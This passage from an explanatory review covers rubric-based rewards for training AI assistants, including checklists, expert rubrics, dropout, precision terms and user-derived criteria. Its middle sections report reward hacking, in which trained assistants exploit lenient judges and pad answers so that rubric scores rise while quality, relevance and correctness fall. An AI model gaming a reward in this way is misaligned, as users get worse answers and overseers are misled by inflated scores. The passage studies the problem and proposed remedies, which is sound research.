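The baseline is normally the average reward for several attempts at the same task, but it can't fall too far below the user's past average. The algorithm divides each attempt's difference from the baseline by how much that user's rewards usually vary. Otherwise, users whose rewards vary widely could dominate the training. If Ana's rewards usually vary by 0.2 points and Ben's by 0.05, an attempt that beats the baseline by 0.1 gets a personal advantage of 0.5 for Ana and 2 for Ben. The algorithm then takes a weighted sum of the personal advantage and the advantage for general quality.

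The 4-billion-parameter agent scored 0.771 out of 1 on a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks. Its score fell to 0.721 without the personal reward, which draws on both a preference model and an LLM judge, and to 0.760 when only the preference model was removed. The records of behaviour therefore seem to add little beyond what the judge infers from the profile. But removing only the interest part or only the conformity part lowered the score more than removing the whole preference model, so it's unclear from these comparisons what each kind of data contributes.

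In a blind comparison on 20 tasks, 15 human experts also preferred the agent to three alternatives, especially for its relevance to the user, though the experts were not the users. Results were more mixed in a test based on merchants' data from a Chinese e-commerce platform. The 8-billion-parameter agent scored 3.14 for how well its advice matched the merchant's profile, while GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 3.89. But GPT-4o scored only 1.00 for the authenticity of its data, compared with 3.41 for the agent, which suggests that advice can match a merchant's profile closely and still be unsafe to act on.

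## Whose standards does a per-prompt rubric express?

Pitis and colleagues found that reward models follow an explicit criterion more accurately than a user profile. A rubric supplies such criteria for each prompt, usually with a weight for each.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, sorts rubrics by whether their criteria are based on the task, the model's own outputs, or outside knowledge such as legal statutes. None of these categories is based on the user who sent the prompt. The closest is a kind of task-based rubric that covers what users expect but don't say, which someone else has to infer.

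### From criteria to training

To train with a rubric reward, a person or a model first writes criteria for a prompt. The assistant writes several responses to it, and an LLM judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0) in each response. A formula combines the marks into one score, which takes the place of a reward model's score in training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use this formula:

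r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here cⱼ is the mark for criterion j and wⱼ is its weight, which is negative for penalty items. A response that meets every desired criterion and triggers no penalty scores 1, while one that mostly triggers penalties can score below 0.

The table shows how a judge might mark a long answer and a short one for the student who asks about photosynthesis an hour before an exam. The rubric is invented, with three desired items and one penalty.

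| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how plants make sugar from light, water and carbon dioxide | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Can be read in five minutes | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Describes both stages of photosynthesis | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Includes details that the exam won't cover | −3 | 1 | 0 |

The long answer scores (5 + 3 − 3) / 12 = 0.42, and the short one scores (5 + 4) / 12 = 0.75.

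A common training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each score with those of the other responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the assistant also wrote two responses that scored 0.58 and 0.25. The four scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the short answer gets an advantage of about 1.3 and the long one about −0.4. The algorithm makes the short answer more likely and the long one less likely. A criterion that all four responses meet has no effect on training because it adds the same amount to every score, and a quality that the rubric leaves out does not affect the scores.

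The rubric's author decides how much the student's deadline counts. If a different author gives the reading time a weight of 1 and the two stages a weight of 6, the long answer scores 0.67 and the short one 0.50. Training then favours the long answer, although the student's request hasn't changed.

Exact weights may matter less in practice than in this example. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, and the trained assistant's score on a medical benchmark rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10, without a formula. This worked best overall, but it leaves the judge to decide which criteria matter most.

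### Criteria extracted from the request

The easiest way to get a rubric is to have a language model write it from the prompt. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this for 130,000 real users' requests to chat assistants. They call their method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF).

Smaller models first wrote responses of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter model then listed the ways a response could fail and weighted each item from 0 to 100. These checklists produced better assistants than checklists written from the request alone on two of three benchmarks, and equally good ones on the third.

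One user asked how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. The checklist covers whether the response explains this (weight 100), flows logically (90), describes several effects (80), contains nothing irrelevant (75) and is concise (75). Only the first item clearly comes from the request. The rest are the model's idea of a good answer, and a fire officer writing a training manual might not want a concise one.

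Viswanathan and colleagues also added one criterion of their own to every checklist, because in early experiments the assistant sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. This criterion has the maximum weight of 100 and requires the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary information, and in a suitable tone. The reward for each of the 130,000 requests therefore includes the researchers' own preference against extra material.

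The judge rates each item from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 ratings to reduce noise. Language models are bad at checking some things, such as how often a letter appears, so a small program also checks the response for these items. RLCF uses the weighted average only to decide which of two responses is better. It keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item and trains the assistant on them with DPO.

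The table compares this with other ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model. FollowBench and InFoBench measure how well a model meets the requirements stated in a request. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give win rates on more general requests. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the training signal | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
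| Same judge without checklists | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a conventional reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The second and fourth rows use the same judge, so the difference between them comes from the checklists. But Skywork did better on both general benchmarks, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Checklists seem to help most when the request spells out what the user wants. On FollowBench, the gain was largest for requirements about content, such as taking inflation into account in an answer about interest rates.

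### Criteria drawn from a reference answer

Medical and scientific questions often contain very little information about what a correct answer includes, so Gunjal and colleagues also gave the model that wrote the rubrics a reference answer to each question. They produced rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 mEq (a unit for the amount of a dissolved salt) but recommends starting with about 150. One of the rubric's two highest-weighted criteria requires the response to recommend about 150 mEq. The standard is therefore the clinical judgment of whoever wrote the reference answer, whether an expert or a stronger language model.

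Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these rubrics, with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their baseline was the same model trained on GPT-4o-mini's overall rating from 1 to 10, given without a rubric or a reference answer. Training on the rubrics gave relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

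A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues helps separate the rubric's effect from the reference answer's. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric and the reference answer each added about 8 points, and together they added 12. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%, so a language model with a good reference answer did about as well as the physicians.

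These results come from a test that resembles the training. HealthBench scores responses on physicians' rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged responses in both training and the main test. A higher score therefore shows that the assistant meets more of the physicians' criteria, not that patients found its answers more helpful. GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, so the smaller gain there is more independent evidence, but only of accuracy.

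### Criteria written by professionals

HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 clinical conversations and 48,562 criteria. Its closest equivalent in law and finance is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), for which 182 professionals wrote 1,100 requests and 19,356 criteria with weights from −10 to +10. One criterion penalizes a response for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. PRBench is a benchmark, but developers could use its rubrics as training rewards, as Gunjal and colleagues did with HealthBench's.

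In PRBench, the professional who wrote each request also wrote its rubric, so the rubric can reflect what that person wanted to know. Some requests are questions the professionals would themselves ask, and for these they are close to being both user and evaluator. Others are questions that clients bring to them. The user is a non-expert in 47% of the legal requests and 26% of the financial ones. A lawyer probably knows what a client needs to be told, but may be worse at judging how much of it the client can follow.

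A second expert reviewed and edited each request and rubric, and an independent expert then marked every criterion as valid or not. The experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that the criteria are professionally sound, but the same procedure makes an unusual personal preference less likely to stay in the rubric. Akyürek and colleagues also required criteria to be objective, meaning that most readers would agree on whether a response meets them. That rule alone doesn't exclude personal taste. Anyone can check whether an answer is under 200 words, for example, but a second expert might still see no reason to require it.

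The professionals were also encouraged to mention the relevant jurisdiction in their requests, partly because this makes the rubrics less subjective. This is a sensible way to supply missing context, because the assistant gets the information as well as the judge.

### Criteria added during training

A rubric's author can't foresee everything an assistant will do once it trains on the rubric. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide has only one criterion, that the response mentions limewater turning milky. A response that meets this criterion gets full marks even if it adds an irrelevant fact about acids, and it gets no extra credit for adding the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

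Their method adds criteria during training. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each pairing one from the current assistant with one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into new weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria, which count towards the reward along with the original rubric.

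The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,500 general prompts. The first column of figures shows scores on human-written rubrics for other prompts, and the rest show AlpacaEval win rates before and after correcting for response length.

| Rubrics used in training | Held-out rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
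| Written by o3-mini | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Written by people | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Written by people, with criteria added in training | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Human-written rubrics raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 16 points, but correcting for length removed the entire gain. The added criteria kept an advantage of about 2 points after the correction. Most of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from longer answers, which some users would presumably like less.

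The general prompts came from real users who had agreed to share them, but annotators wrote the rubrics. The new criteria don't add the user's standards either, because o3-mini is given only the prompt, the existing rubric and the assistant's responses. Its comparisons can reveal a difference between two responses, but not which one the user would prefer.

DR Tulu (2025), a system for writing long research reports, also revises its rubrics during training and bases some criteria on what the assistant finds in its searches. This adds information about the subject to the rubrics, but not about the person asking.

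### How models' criteria compare with experts'

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse models' criteria are than human experts'. It contains 1,147 hard pairs of responses from existing benchmarks that recorded which response people preferred. In many of these pairs, the worse response was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Experts wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each request.

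Language models tried to pick the better of two responses with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the experts' rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of the seven models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
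| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Judges using their own rubrics typically reached about 58%, and the experts' rubrics raised most judges' scores by about 27 points. The scores with judges' own rubrics were low partly because of which pairs were chosen. In the study by Viswanathan and colleagues, model-written checklists identified the better response in 90% of the chat examples in RewardBench, an older and easier benchmark.

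The criteria are the main problem, rather than the models' ability to apply them. Two people who judged 100 of the pairs were right 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics, but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. More computation didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four rubrics per request and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two of the experts' criteria per request.

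One request was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The user gave no interest rate. One response asked for it, and the other assumed 3% and calculated a result. The experts' rubric required the response to notice the missing information, ask for it, and avoid calculating from a guess. The model's rubric mainly checked the arithmetic, so the response that asked for the rate failed because it contained no number.

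Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the experts' lists. The paper calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is probably too harsh because the matching was strict. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary a sample of criteria were, it classed only 17.9% of the model-written ones as irrelevant or invented, compared with 10.1% of the experts'. Some of the unmatched criteria may be reasonable ones that the experts didn't list.

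### The experts are evaluators too

For *RubricBench*, two experts independently wrote criteria from the request alone. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions, keeping the criteria the experts agreed on and removing any that were subjective, ambiguous or inessential. This is a good way to produce reliable criteria, but it tends to remove matters of taste, such as length and tone, unless the request mentions them.

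Like any rubric written from the prompt alone, the experts' criteria can add only population-level information. They evidently capture much of this information, since they predict the recorded preferences about 85% of the time.

An individual user may still want something else. Someone asking about savings may need only a rough idea, and might prefer an answer like "about 291,000 at 3%, if you deposit the whole 120,000 now; what rate do you expect?" That response asks for the missing rate, but it breaks the experts' rule against calculating from a guess. The rule may suit most people, since an invented interest rate can mislead them, but the experts, not the user, decided how to treat an uncertain request. The 27-point gap is between two kinds of evaluator, so closing it would not necessarily close the gap between evaluator and user.

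### What rubrics have in their favour

A rubric at least makes the evaluator's assumptions visible. Another request in *RubricBench* was for Java code that converts any SQL query into one for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The model's rubric required a particular software library that the user had not mentioned. Anyone who reads the rubric can see that requirement and delete it. If a conventional reward model had learned to favour the same library, its score would not show why, and a developer would have to run many comparisons to find out.

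In many requests, users also state most of what they want. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the checklist in Viswanathan and colleagues' study has two items: the text is in Spanish, and it is an accurate and complete translation. Without the checklist, the judge gave 100 points both to a good translation and to a garbled mixture of several languages. With it, the scores were 95.2 and 0. Knowing more about the user would hardly improve this checklist, because it follows almost entirely from the request.

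Most requests probably fall between this one and the question about dyspraxia, where the model supplied most of the criteria. Developers could label each criterion as stated by the user or added by the rubric's author. Reviewers would then know which criteria to question, and an LLM judge could give the added ones less weight.

Users are best placed to correct the added criteria, by editing them or writing their own. But the people who sent the 130,000 requests in Viswanathan and colleagues' data never saw the checklists, so the fire officer, if that is who asked about dyspraxia, could not object that the answer didn't need to be concise.

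## What happens to qualities that a rubric leaves out?

The invented rubric for the photosynthesis question has no criterion for tone, so a condescending answer that met its criteria would get the same score as a friendly one, though the student might find it much less helpful.

Training on a rubric can go wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something users want. A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes about the criteria but can't make up for an omission.

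### Criteria credited by mistake

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics from the public collection RubricHub. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in some training runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same responses on the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

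Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the assistant's apparent gains between checks were spurious. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

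Many of the mistakes were simple. If a criterion requires a response to recommend a blood test and explain why, a judge might give credit for the recommendation alone. Judges also credited claims that a response only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the assistant write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the assistant learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the point where the panel's scores peaked. But it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, because it only measures how close the assistant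 has come to answers written for the rubric.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

To look for qualities the rubric left out, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical assistant trained with the strong judge to the original model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained assistant on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

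| Quality | Original model | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewards a response for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, while only 8.6% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can ramble or mislead. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the assistant met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that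 these are correlations. They did not retrain the assistant on a more balanced rubric to test the explanation.

### Small extras can outweigh a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in clinical consultation and proposed a different cause. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical rubrics, then measured two scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the main decision right, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

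Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from 3,000 characters to 11,700. When the prompt was "My baby has a fever", the trained assistant wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these was that the referral should not be buried in text.

The paper attributes the problem to adding up the criteria scores, because a response that misses the crucial criterion can make up the points on others. To test this before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical questions. Adding a mention of a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase could change it.

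Their remedy, *protocol-level rubrics*, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a response gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. This invented rubric for the fever question shows the difference.

| Group | Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to get help | A baby under three months needs urgent care | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| When to get help | Lists warning signs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
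| Care at home | Advises on fluids | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Care at home | Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With an ordinary sum, both answers score 6 out of 10. With groups, A gets none of the first group's 6 points and scores 4 out of 10, while B still scores 6. In the full method, a language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

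Protocol-level rubrics raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them achieved most of the appropriateness gain, raising the score to 34.9. Halving the maximum answer length had almost no effect (27.1), so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Even the full method left appropriateness well below the original model's 54.1, partly because the groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the total.

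Omissions matter too. Appropriateness rose to 34.2 when the researchers kept the ordinary sum and added one criterion requiring the response to answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding the same criterion to the protocol-level rubrics raised it to 43.1. Each explanation therefore accounts for part of the loss.

The judge seems to have treated the new criterion mainly as a check for extra material, even though the criterion sounds as if it takes the user into account. It marked the criterion unmet for 54% of the original model's answers, and for 82% after the researchers padded those answers with terms from the rubric. Deleting the key sentence instead raised the figure only to 57%.

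Fine-tuning on example answers worked better than training with any of these rewards. A model fine-tuned on answers from RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, scored 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as the model trained with protocol-level rubrics. Those answers may have come from stronger models, and the fine-tuned model did worse on a medical exam. Still, using a rubric to select good answers may do less harm than training an assistant against it for hundreds of steps.

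### Longer answers are sometimes preferred

The same paper also reports on assistants trained for science, dialogue and writing. Two LLM judges compared the trained assistants' answers with the original model's, without a rubric or knowing which was which. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the trained assistant, and the change in appropriateness, measured here with four general criteria, such as adapting to the user's stated context and avoiding repetition.

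| Field | Appropriateness | Preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 34% | 6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 99% | 10% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 76% | 55% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 100% | 99% |

In dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained assistant, although GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly in dialogue. Training on an incomplete rubric therefore doesn't always produce worse answers. The paper doesn't establish why writing improved, but suggests that writers may work new material into a text instead of tacking it on.

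In science, the judges disagreed almost completely about the same answers. The answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently gave the completeness more weight than the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. Users may well be divided in the same way, since length was the leading cause of disagreement between annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study. Neither judge's verdict shows which answer a particular user would have preferred.

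A judge without a rubric still has instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told their panel to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those standards are sensible for medical advice, but the researchers chose them. The panel members agreed fairly well with human experts about whether a response met a given criterion. That supports the results on wrongly credited criteria, but it doesn't show that patients would prefer the original model's answers.

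### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to stop assistants from exploiting individual criteria. If every rubric includes "well-organized", an assistant may learn to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the question. Their method makes this habit less reliable in four steps:

1. The assistant writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the judge marks them on the full rubric.
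2. The algorithm removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, keeping at least three.
3. It scores all 16 responses on the criteria that remain, so that the comparison between them is fair.
4. The next time the prompt comes up, it draws a new random selection.

Suppose two responses each score 6 points higher than a third response. The first leads on one criterion with a weight of 6, and the second leads on six criteria with a weight of 1 each. If the algorithm drops each criterion with a probability of one half, both leads average 3 points. But the first response loses its entire lead half the time, while the second does so only once in 64 times. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from improvements across many criteria than from an improvement on one.

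Yang and colleagues trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they checked the models with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on medical and scientific benchmarks not used in training. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical assistant's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, then declined while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. In this pattern, called *over-optimisation*, further training improves the reward but makes the responses worse.

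Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly changed, so the benefit was mostly a slower decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical assistant slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few remained to cover what a good answer needs.

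Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, so dropping one may leave the other in place. If a requirement appears twice, dropping each copy with probability one half removes it completely only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores in both fields.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded against rubrics, so these gains mainly reflect fewer judging errors and less overfitting to particular criteria. Dropout can't add a quality that the full rubric leaves out, because it only selects at random from that rubric's criteria.

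### Taking away credit for unnecessary sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, address padding and false claims directly. They point out that a rubric reward measures *recall*, the share of the desired content that a response contains. They add *precision*, the share of the response that is both necessary and correct, which they calculate as follows:

1. A language model splits the response into sentences.
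2. It marks which sentences help to meet each criterion. Each criterion has one point, which these sentences share equally.
3. It sets a threshold, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total from all the criteria reaches it.
4. It separately checks whether each sentence is factually correct.
5. Precision is the number of sentences that pass both checks, divided by the number of sentences.

If three sentences each say only to give a baby fluids, each gets a third of a point. All three fall below the 0.5 threshold for counting as necessary, whereas a single sentence with that advice would get a full point.

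The reward combines the two measures:

reward = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

β sets how much recall counts relative to precision, and they count equally when β is 1. With β at 1, a response with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, while one with 0.6 on both scores 0.6. An ordinary average would give 0.5 and 0.6, so this formula makes it harder to make up for padding by covering more criteria.

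The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on RubricHub's medical questions. GPT-5.4 judged the responses. The last column shows how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's when judging without a rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
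| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Recall and precision, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Two general criteria, which required every part of the response to be necessary and factually correct, barely helped. Adding criteria during training, as Rezaei and colleagues proposed, raised the preference rate only to 10.6%. A precision term kept most of the gain in recall while making answers far shorter. In science, the preference rate rose from 38.6% with the ordinary rubric to 61.5% with the precision term and β set to 1.25.

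These rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When Ryu and colleagues repeated the medical comparison with a different prompt for the judge, the precision method's rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, and the rate for a variant that measured precision with criteria written before training rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They left the ordinary rubric out of the second comparison, so its 3.1% may also depend partly on the prompt. Because a new prompt can turn a clear loss into a clear win, these rates are weak evidence of how users would choose.

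The precision term also makes some omissions more harmful. It treats any sentence that doesn't help meet a criterion as unnecessary, even if the user would value it. Suppose a frightened parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has no criterion for reassurance. A sentence telling the parent that most fevers pass within a few days would add nothing to the reward under an ordinary rubric, but with the precision term it lowers the reward, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

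## Can a rubric be drawn from the user's own words and corrections?

The frightened parent could have supplied the missing criterion in a sentence, such as "please tell me if this usually passes". Several recent methods take criteria from what users write or do. They differ in how directly users state their criteria, and so in how much a language model has to infer.

### Users who write their own rubric

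The most direct method is to let users define the criteria. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, describe a web tool for this. The user starts with a blank table, names criteria such as "clarity", describes three to six levels of quality for each, and sets weights that add up to 100. GPT-4.1 then assigns a text one level per criterion:

score = (w₁ · s₁ + w₂ · s₂ + …) / L

Here w is a criterion's weight, s is the level the text reached, and L is the number of levels. With weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, a text scores 56 out of 100. The user can ask why a score isn't higher and request edits that would raise it.

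Naming a quality is easier than describing four levels of it, so users can have GPT-4.1 write the descriptions. It can also suggest criteria or draft a replacement rubric. Users decide what to keep, but those who accept every suggestion end up with mostly GPT-4.1's criteria.

Bai and colleagues ran two experiments with real people, most of them students. In one, 48 participants revised essays, and in the other, 36 wrote rubrics for advertisements and student speeches. In each experiment, one group received a score and a general comment, another a rubric with unexplained scores, and a third the full tool. GPT-4.1 scored the results out of 100, and participants rated helpfulness from −3 to +3.

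| | General comment | Unexplained rubric | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in essays | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Quality of new rubrics | 78.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 |
| Helpfulness when writing rubrics | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The essay result is weak evidence about user-defined criteria, because nobody in that experiment wrote their own. The two groups that saw a rubric used an established one for English learners' essays. In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 scored the new rubrics on whether their criteria fitted the task, their levels were distinct and their wording was descriptive. iRULER had guided its users on the same three points. A high score therefore shows that a rubric is well made, but not that it captures what its author wanted. Participants who used iRULER didn't report a significantly greater sense of control in either experiment.

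A smaller study by Bai and colleagues followed six people who wrote a rubric, applied it to a text and revised it about twice on average. One noticed that a criterion for organisation also measured grammar, and decided to narrow it. Seeing a criterion applied evidently helps people work out what they meant by it. Another participant found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the text at once, and someone who only wants a quick answer is unlikely to make that effort. The researchers used the rubrics to revise texts, not to train an assistant.

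### Explanations that come with a question

Salemi and Zamani (2025) built the *LaMP-QA* benchmark from users' explanations of why they were asking a question. According to *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025), each entry has a question, the same person's earlier questions, an account of what they want to know and why, and a rubric whose criteria come from that account. Like *Personalized RewardBench*, LaMP-QA therefore has criteria for one user's question, here drawn from something the user wrote.

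Turning the user's explanation into a list of criteria requires interpretation. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to quit their job. The person is exhausted, can't tell burnout from real unhappiness with the job, and has enough money to make a change. The criterion "helps distinguish burnout from a bad job" follows quite directly from this. But the remark about money could mean either that the user wants advice on the financial risk or that the answer can skip it.

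Salemi and Zamani report that giving models the personal context improved their results by up to 39%. Amirizaniani and colleagues went further and used the rubrics as a training reward. Their assistant first lists what the user may be trying to achieve, then answers. The reward is

r = λ₁ · (rubric score) − λ₂ · (penalty for a generic answer) − λ₃ · (excess length of the list)

where the λs are weights. An LLM judge gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points, and the rubric score is the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The middle term compares the answer with one that a frozen model wrote without considering the user's aims. The penalty grows if the two answers are similar or if the generic one meets the criteria better.

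Across six models, this training beat the strongest alternative by about 7.5% on average. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rubric score rose from 0.41 to 0.45. The penalty for generic answers seems to have been essential, because without it every model scored within 0.01 of a simpler method, fine-tuning on the best of five answers according to the same rubrics.

Qwen2.5-32B scored the answers in both training and the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The people who asked the questions never rated the answers.

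What the assistant can read also matters. Amirizaniani and colleagues present the task as inferring a user's aims from a single question, but their formal definition of the input includes the explanation. An assistant that reads the explanation can respond to what this user said, while one that sees only the question can learn only what people who ask such questions tend to want. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) makes this difference in access explicit by showing LaMP-QA's criteria to a teacher model during training, while the student model has to learn to answer without them.

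### Turning a correction into criteria

Users more often react to an answer than explain themselves beforehand. Suppose Maya, an invented home baker, asks why her sourdough is dense. The assistant replies like a textbook and begins by explaining what yeast does. She writes back, "too formal, and I already know the basics". A language model might turn this into two criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
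|---|---|
| Uses a relaxed, conversational tone | 3 |
| Leaves out introductory explanations | 5 |

Both criteria suit the next draft about sourdough. Then Maya asks how to register a bread stall as a business, which she has never done. Two answers are equally relaxed, but the first explains what "turnover" means and the second assumes she knows. The first scores 3/8 and the second scores 1. The tone criterion still works, but the one about introductions now rewards the answer she can't follow.

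Her correction was accurate, but the model took "the basics" to mean the basics of everything, rather than of baking or of sourdough. The criterion "Leaves out introductory explanations of baking" would have avoided this mistake, though it might fail when she first tries croissants. Her message doesn't specify which basics she meant, so the assistant would have to ask her or wait for another correction.

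### Testing inferred criteria on further comments

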